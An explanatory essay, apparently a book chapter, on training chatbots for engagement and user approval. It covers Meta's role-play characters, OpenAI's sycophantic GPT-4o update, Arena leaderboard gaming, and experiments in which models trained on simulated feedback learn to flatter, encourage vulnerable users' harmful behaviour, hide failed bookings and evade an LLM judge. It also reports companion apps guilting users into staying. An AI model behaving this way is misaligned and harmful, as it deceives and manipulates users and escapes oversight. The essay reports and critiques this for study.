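The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the shipwreck reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will choose the shipwreck reply. If the annotator does, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chooses the other reply, the loss is 1.31, and training raises that reply's score relative to the shipwreck reply's. As a check, the team also trained a second model that reads both replies together and picks a winner.

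Meta also tried learning from users' actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the bot was thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained on those votes learned to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after an update to GPT-4o. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, even when these led to a better answer. The team therefore used these signals only to help select training examples, and relied mainly on the annotators.

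Next, the program generates several replies to each message in a new set of conversations and keeps the highest-scoring reply if its score passes a threshold. Fine-tuning on these replies makes the chatbot more likely to write similar ones. The training data also includes safety examples and general material from Llama 3.1, the Meta model the chatbot is based on. A short extra round of training on preferred and rejected replies fixes urgent problems with safety or style.

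The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot can drift from earlier versions. This step optimises only the next reply and doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation. In an A/B test, a model trained this way on conversations with the latest version got 10.6% more activity per active user than one trained on older conversations.

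If the new version passes a set of offline tests, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

### Breadth and depth

The A/B tests have two main measures. Breadth is the average share of days on which people in the group were active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who were active at all. For a group of *n* users:

breadth = (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ)/*n*

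depth = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ)/(*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₙ)

*Y* is the share of days on which a user was active, *S* is that user's total activity, and *A* is 1 if the user did anything and 0 otherwise. Meta reports the percentage difference between the test and control groups, which it calls lift.

In this invented example, each group has four users and the test lasts seven days:

| | Control: days active | Control: messages | Test: days active | Test: messages |
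|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 7 | 70 | 7 | 70 |
| Second user | 4 | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| Third user | 3 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Fourth user | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Result** | **Breadth 50%** | **Depth 40** | **Breadth 53.6%** | **Depth 31** |

Breadth rises by 7.1%, but depth falls by 22.5% because the fourth user's four messages bring down the average. Nobody in the test group sends fewer messages than their counterpart. A single user can also raise depth. If the fourth user had stayed away and the first had sent 100 messages instead of 70, depth would have risen by 25% and breadth would not have changed.

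### Results of the A/B tests

The table shows the eight versions that Meta released after the launch. The win rates show how often the reward model scored each version's replies higher than those of the one before it, first on conversations from the public and then on conversations with Meta's own testers.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, public | Win rate, testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
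| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight models improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Seven did rise on each measure, but only six rose on both, because V8 fell in breadth and V12 in depth. After allowing for chance, five models had a clear gain in breadth and five in depth. Even so, the tests were large and randomised, and they leave little doubt that the method can raise engagement.

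### Why V12 failed

V12 had the highest win rate on public conversations, but its users were less active than those who still had the older model. This is an example of overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and its scores are most reliable for replies that resemble them. If training changes the chatbot too much, it writes replies unlike any the annotators judged. The reward model will overrate some of these, and reinforcement learning will make them more common along with the good ones.

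Meta's reward models only roughly matched annotators' preferences. The one trained on data up to late December 2024 agreed with annotators on 75% of pairs from saved conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats, compared with 50% for random guessing. Earlier models did little better than guessing on live chats that annotators judged after the models' training ended.

After V12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed within this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% on public conversations and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates, which was 27 percentage points for V12 and 11 for V14, is a better sign of what was wrong with V12. Any warning threshold is a guess, because there has been only one clear failure.

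A better reward model wouldn't solve every problem of this kind. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward emoji use. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Those messages often come from previous versions of the chatbot, so a habit can carry over from one version to the next even if it isn't rewarded.

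### How the replies changed

The chatbot became more cheerful and lectured people less. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose by 33%, from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8. The share with a preachy tone fell by 31%, from 26.9% in V3 to 18.6% in V6. Another AI model judged the tone. Nie and colleagues present both changes as trends across all 15 versions, but their full results table has no figures for positive sentiment after V8 or for preachy tone after V6. Most of the change therefore came before the public launch. No experiment tested whether a more cheerful tone by itself made people chat more.

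Images are easier to link to engagement. V9 let users ask a character for a picture, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only version. V10 could send pictures without being asked when the model predicted that one would enrich the chat. Breadth rose by another 2.1%, although V10 included other improvements.

Some of the changes were improvements by almost any standard. Replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, and refusals of harmless requests in internal tests fell from 19.6% in V1 to 14.6% in V15. But other abilities declined. V7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model, though few people ask role-play characters for help with mathematics.

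### Safety, welfare and outsiders

Meta checks for safety at several points. Software screens new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and blocks those that break the rules. People review uncertain cases. Before release, a new version must pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. The published results include rates of mistaken refusals but no rate of unsafe replies, so readers can't tell whether safety improved or worsened as engagement rose.

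None of the published outcomes measures users' later welfare. Nie and colleagues describe the characters as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they measure only activity, the quality and style of replies, and performance on standard tests. Depth, like session length on a feed, is the same whether an hour with a character comforts lonely users or leaves them regretting it. Breadth may reflect some of this regret, but a week is short compared with the year that Facebook's notification test took.

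The outcomes also don't measure effects on people outside the conversation. The privacy filters partly protect these people by removing identifying details from the training data. But an annotator may well find a chatbot character who calls the user's sister disloyal more engaging than one who is fair to her.

### Training for longer chats and return visits

Companies were training chatbots for engagement before Meta's project. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the method used by Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. Chai trained a reward model on its users' behaviour instead of annotators' judgements, labelling a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it. Without changing the chatbot itself, the app then had it write four possible replies each time and sent the one that the reward model scored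 highest.

This approach lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a separate 30-day test, Chai compared three things that the reward model could predict:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that increased conversation length the most improved retention, the share of users who return, the least. Avoiding replies that users disliked barely lengthened their chats but made them more likely to come back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar tension in data from Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, where the people with the longest sessions had fewer sessions overall. This is only a correlation, and people who want to try a chatbot only once may prefer long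 sessions.

Retention is harder than conversation length to raise with tricks, and it is the main measure for a chatbot with a more serious purpose. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tuned Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, to increase the number of users who returned the next day. They changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, but not the model's weights. In each of eight cycles, AI agents looked for weaknesses in recent conversations and proposed new instructions. Clinical experts reviewed the proposals, and the company tested up to three of them on users for about 48 hours.

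Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day retention. This overstates the gain, because the candidate that does best in a noisy test usually does so partly by chance. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues put the gain at 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the eight cycles had a clear effect on their own.

The paper gives three reasons for using retention as a proxy for benefit. The app, Ash, records retention automatically, whereas questionnaires about symptoms burden users and many people don't complete them. Earlier research on Ash found that people who used it more had larger improvements in depression symptoms. And the company can't study long-term benefits until enough people keep using the app.

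The second reason is the most important and the easiest to doubt. People who are getting better may find it easier to keep up a daily habit, so recovery could explain their use. Even if using Ash does help, the extra people a new prompt brings back may not get better. Zhu and colleagues call retention "a convenient proxy" and acknowledge that symptoms change too slowly for them to test each new prompt by its effect on symptoms.

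Software checks every candidate prompt for unsafe or sycophantic replies, and a candidate that gets worse on either can't win, whatever its effect on retention. This rule excluded a prompt in the fourth cycle that asked for brief replies. Its effect on retention was acceptable, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the existing prompt. Retention didn't always favour flattery. A change labelled "Honest over agreeable" won the fifth cycle, one of the two with a clear effect. The final prompt also tells Ash to respect a user's wish to drop a subject and not to look for hidden emotions behind a practical question.

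### What goes with longer conversations?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their families' accounts, had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. The researchers used another AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

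Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. These comparisons account for each message's position in the conversation.

These correlations don't show that the chatbot's declarations kept people talking. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot is likely both to say so and to stay for hours. The chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so, which suggests that it often followed the user's lead. The 19 people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the study has no comparison group of ordinary users. It also can't show that the developer trained the model to behave like this.

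Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, including threats against employees of an AI company. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, 33% in a chart and 17% in the text. Both are worrying, but they come from a small number of messages by an unusual group of users.

The evidence is stronger on what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two researchers judged the app's reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The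 sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did so in none of its replies.

The researchers then tested whether such answers keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and send it a goodbye, and chose the bot's answer at random. After a polite farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the polite one. Because the answers were assigned at random, this is evidence that they caused people to stay, though the extra time was short and the participants had no history with the bot.

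People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" answer were more curious than those who got a polite farewell, but didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did. In the first experiment, anger also seemed to play a part, as some people stayed to tell the bot off. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative answer, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. A count of messages would include these repeated goodbyes, although Irvine and colleagues had assumed that people talk for longer when they find a chatbot's replies captivating.

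Complaints might not correct the problem. In another experiment, people who read a clingy or controlling answer were more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. Answers that promised one more thing had kept people longest, but they did not have this effect.

It is unclear why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues mention training, developers' instructions and unintended effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. On some of the apps, the answers came from popular characters, and a character whose creator made it a jealous boyfriend might protest at a goodbye even if nobody had trained it to raise engagement. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, two years after it described training a reward model to keep people talking.

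## What happens when users' votes shape a model's behaviour?

Meta decided against training its chatbot characters mainly on users' thumbs-up votes, because those votes taught a model to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI added similar votes to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days.

### A new signal in the reward

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model on good answers written by people or other models, then using reinforcement learning. Each reply's score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's choice of signals and their weights shapes how the model behaves.

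The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how an extra signal can change the outcome. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is quitting his job to sell hand-painted umbrellas. ChatGPT could candidly point out that he has no customers yet or flatter him by calling the idea inspired.

| Reply | Main signal | Users' votes | Total, main signal only | Total, 70% main signal and 30% votes |
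|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Training now favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher and has more than twice the weight of the votes. With these scores, that happens whenever votes make up more than a quarter of the total weight.

Besides using users' votes, the update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier chats and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed.

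Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and users are often angry at someone outside the conversation.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The update did well in offline tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

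A/B tests also suggested that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. These tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things. A model that has learned to win votes is likely to do well on them, so they were a weak check on this change.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly reported. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

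The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

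OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some models early. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

### Return visits as a measure of success

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that, to choose the update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and compared a shortlist in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking.

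The newspaper also reports that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success by then. OpenAI partly confirmed this in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It added that it cares more about whether users get done what they came to do than about how long they spend. But its account of the April update mentions only "usage patterns", so the claim that return visits helped HH win comes only from the employees.

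The rollback may have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which the newspaper describes as sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show that votes or return rates caused the crises, because there is no comparison group and some of these people might have become ill anyway.

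Return visits still mattered to OpenAI later that year. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The newer version was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It flattered users less and was more likely to challenge delusions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, and some users protested that they had lost a friend. The company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

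OpenAI (2026) said on 29 January that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It said it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because these improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. If the total includes people with free accounts, most of them could not. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% would still be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them were building their own versions before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

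OpenAI went ahead with the removal. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still use the model through the API, the interface that connects it to other programs. One version, chatgpt-4o-latest, was due to be removed from the API too on 16 February, according to a report carried by Ground News.

People disagree about how agreeable a chatbot should be. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found chatbots' praise irritating. One, who was starting a company, deliberately suggested bad ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted a reply that affirmed them. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related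 to sycophancy, so they can't say how common either view is among ordinary users.

Adding up votes hides disagreement among users. If 70% of voters like a warmer reply, training makes the model warmer for everyone, including people the warmth irritates or harms. Public complaints aren't a reliable guide either. The most vocal users hated HH, although people in the A/B test had liked it, and the campaign for GPT-4o came from a minority who cared intensely.

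### How blind votes become a rating

Votes had shaped GPT-4o well before the April update. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

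In December 2025 Altman told OpenAI staff to make "better use of user signals". He also wrote that the company should top rankings such as LM Arena, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, which relays the Journal's reporting.

Arena, formerly LM Arena, is a public leaderboard that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request and sees replies from two models without knowing which model wrote which. The visitor then votes for the better reply or declares a tie.

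Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports and online games. It resembles the formula that Meta used to train its reward model, but on a larger scale. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, then:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, with no ties. The gap that best fits this result is:

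*d* = 400 × log₁₀(64/36) ≈ 100 points

If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against a third model, C, then B's rating is about 70 points above C's. That puts A about 170 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would win about 73% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. In practice, software fits the ratings of all the models at once.

This is efficient, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model, when a programmer and a poet might rank the same three models in opposite orders. Averaging each model's wins would be worse, because it would favour models that happened to face weak opponents.

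### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the announcement on his blog.

The organisers published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's model. The Decoder (2025) found that this version gave longer replies than its rivals, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The organisers then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

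Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for "conversationality". As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the rules didn't expressly forbid custom versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But a developer who chose Maverick for its score would have received a model with a different style and a much lower rank.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

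The experimental Maverick was one of many versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the month before the release. They analysed data on about two million contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Meta competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

When many variants are tested, part of the best one's score is usually due to luck, as with the prompts tested for Ash, the mental-health chatbot. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

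LMArena, as the organisation then called itself, correctly replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error, which was about 20 points either way. But a company that publishes only its best result can benefit from that error. If 27 identical models had the same margin, the best score would be roughly 20 points too high on average. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of votes against its rival, but 20 points can move it several places in the ranking when scores are close.

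The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulations give inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

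Collecting new votes corrects a score that was inflated by luck, but not one that was inflated by style. If a variant wins because it flatters voters or uses more emoticons, more votes will confirm that people like it. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, but "best" here means most popular with voters. Willison, responding to an earlier reply from the organisers, argued that private testing gives companies an incentive to game the leaderboard.

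Large companies also receive more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. In one experiment, they increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show how much the data would help with human voters. It also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

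### Correcting for style, and Arena in late 2026

Since 2024 the leaderboard has been able to adjust its ratings for length and formatting, a method called style control. The software estimates how much these features affect votes across all models and subtracts their effect. Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes, a gap of 100 points, but A's replies are much longer. If the extra length alone would win 57% of votes between otherwise equal models, it accounts for about 49 of those points, leaving an adjusted gap of about 51.

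Style control can overcorrect, because some replies are longer for a good reason, such as including a step that the other reply left out. It also works only for features that software can count, and flattery and false confidence are harder to count than bullet points.

Arena has since become a large business, reaching $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. Arena earns most of its revenue by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies (Constantin, 2026), so some of its customers have a strong interest in its rankings.

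Arena still invites the public to vote, but it now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks. In October it added an Alignment Index. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the index checks whether models do things users didn't ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Checking attributions may protect some third parties, since a chatbot can harm people by crediting them with things they never said.

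### What a voter can judge

Votes are a good measure of what users know best, such as whether a joke is funny, an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone. They also cover the requests that people really make, which multiple-choice exams can't. Smith, Ermis and colleagues, who are critics of the leaderboard, agree in conference slides about their study that large-scale voting can provide a valuable signal when done well. OpenAI likewise says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

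Factual errors are much harder for voters to notice. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and checking two replies takes longer than choosing the one that sounds better. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit. One reply says it depends on her contract, and the other says no and cites a law that doesn't exist. She may well vote for the second and discover the mistake only weeks later, after her vote has counted.

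Surge AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer containing a false claim about *The Wizard of Oz*. The percentage is hard to interpret because random votes would have led to about the same rate of disagreement, yet they couldn't produce the consistent differences between models that the leaderboard shows. Surge may have chosen an unusual sample or judged the answers by a different standard. It also has a commercial interest in showing that expert reviewers do better than the public.

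A voter can usually recognise a reply that harms someone else, but has little reason to vote against it. Suppose a man is angry about a leaking tap and asks two models for a review that calls his plumber a fraud. One writes it, and the other asks whether the plumber has had a chance to come back and fix the leak. The man votes for the first model and posts its review, and the plumber has no say in the vote.

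## Does training on audience approval make models deceptive?

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o leaves open how much users' votes contributed. An experiment can isolate the effect of approval by training a model on it and comparing the model before and after. Most use simulated users, because training a chatbot on real people who might reward it for harming them would be expensive and hard to justify.

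### Training a chatbot to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They put it in four situations:

| Situation | What the user brings | What could win approval |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A problem such as gambling, theft or violence | Encouraging the behaviour |
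| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Hiding the fact that the booking tool has failed |
| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Playing down the risks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's own views | Agreeing, however extreme the views |

Another AI model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. From each batch of 160 conversations, the researchers treated the ten with the highest ratings as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the ten with the lowest as if users had given them a thumbs-down. A training method called KTO then made replies like those in the top ten more likely and replies like those in the bottom ten less likely. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

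Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every conversation outside action advice. Within a few rounds of training, and without being told to deceive anyone, it was encouraging drug use and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. It sometimes tried to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." If she approves of the reply, training makes similar replies more likely, even though the pharmacy would lose the medicine.

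Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who choose the harmful action in the advice setting have a good experience. They wanted to find out whether training on approval can make a model deceptive, not how often it does.

### Finding the vulnerable few

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

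A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If a share *g* of users is gameable, the average rating changes as follows:

encouraging everyone: 3*g* − 3(1 − *g*)

encouraging only gameable users: 3*g*

When 2% of users are gameable (*g* = 0.02), encouraging everyone lowers the average by 2.88 points, but encouraging only the gameable users raises it by 0.06. Encouraging only those users raises the average however few of them there are. A company that tracked the average would see a tiny improvement.

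The chatbot needs some clue about which users are gameable, but the clue doesn't have to relate to vulnerability. In one test, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, yet the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made it more careful.

In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to distinguish them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Training on one group's approval can therefore harm users who never rewarded the behaviour. Half the users in this test were gameable, and these rates would probably change with a different mix.

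### Why safety training and a judge helped so little

One remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. The harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The chatbot did improve on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores were the same as before training. This may be because the chatbot misbehaves only when it sees certain clues, which a general test is unlikely to contain.

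The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. They tried guiding the judge with a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline cases and still became consistently harmful. In the booking setting, the judge missed subtler behaviour, even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered customers away from making them, which is harder to notice.

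### What happened with other models

Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A later paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), suggests that greater size can either reduce or increase the harm. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. Half the simulated users were gameable.

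In therapy conversations, larger models learned to exploit gameable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between model size and harm. In the other two settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 for action advice and +0.72 for political questions.

To explain the reversal, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the models they were therapists was enough to remove the link between size and greater harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only when the researchers also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and made both groups write in the same style. Larger models seem better both at following a cautious role and at noticing from someone's tone that they want approval.

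Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training protected the larger chat models. They also suggest that the training method matters. They used GRPO, which compared five replies to the same message, so a model that rarely wrote harmful replies had little chance to learn from them. Williams and colleagues used KTO and selected the extremes from 160 conversations, so a single harmful reply with a high rating could enter the training data.

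There is weaker evidence that dishonesty learned from users spreads to unrelated tasks. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations with simulated therapy users and then tested it separately for deception. It behaved deceptively in 27.9% of cases when none of the users had been biased towards harmful advice, 30.5% when 10% had, 28.8% when 20% had and 36.5% when all had. Hu and colleagues emphasise the rise at 10%, but it is small and largely disappears at 20%.

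### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that do better than a rival's. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

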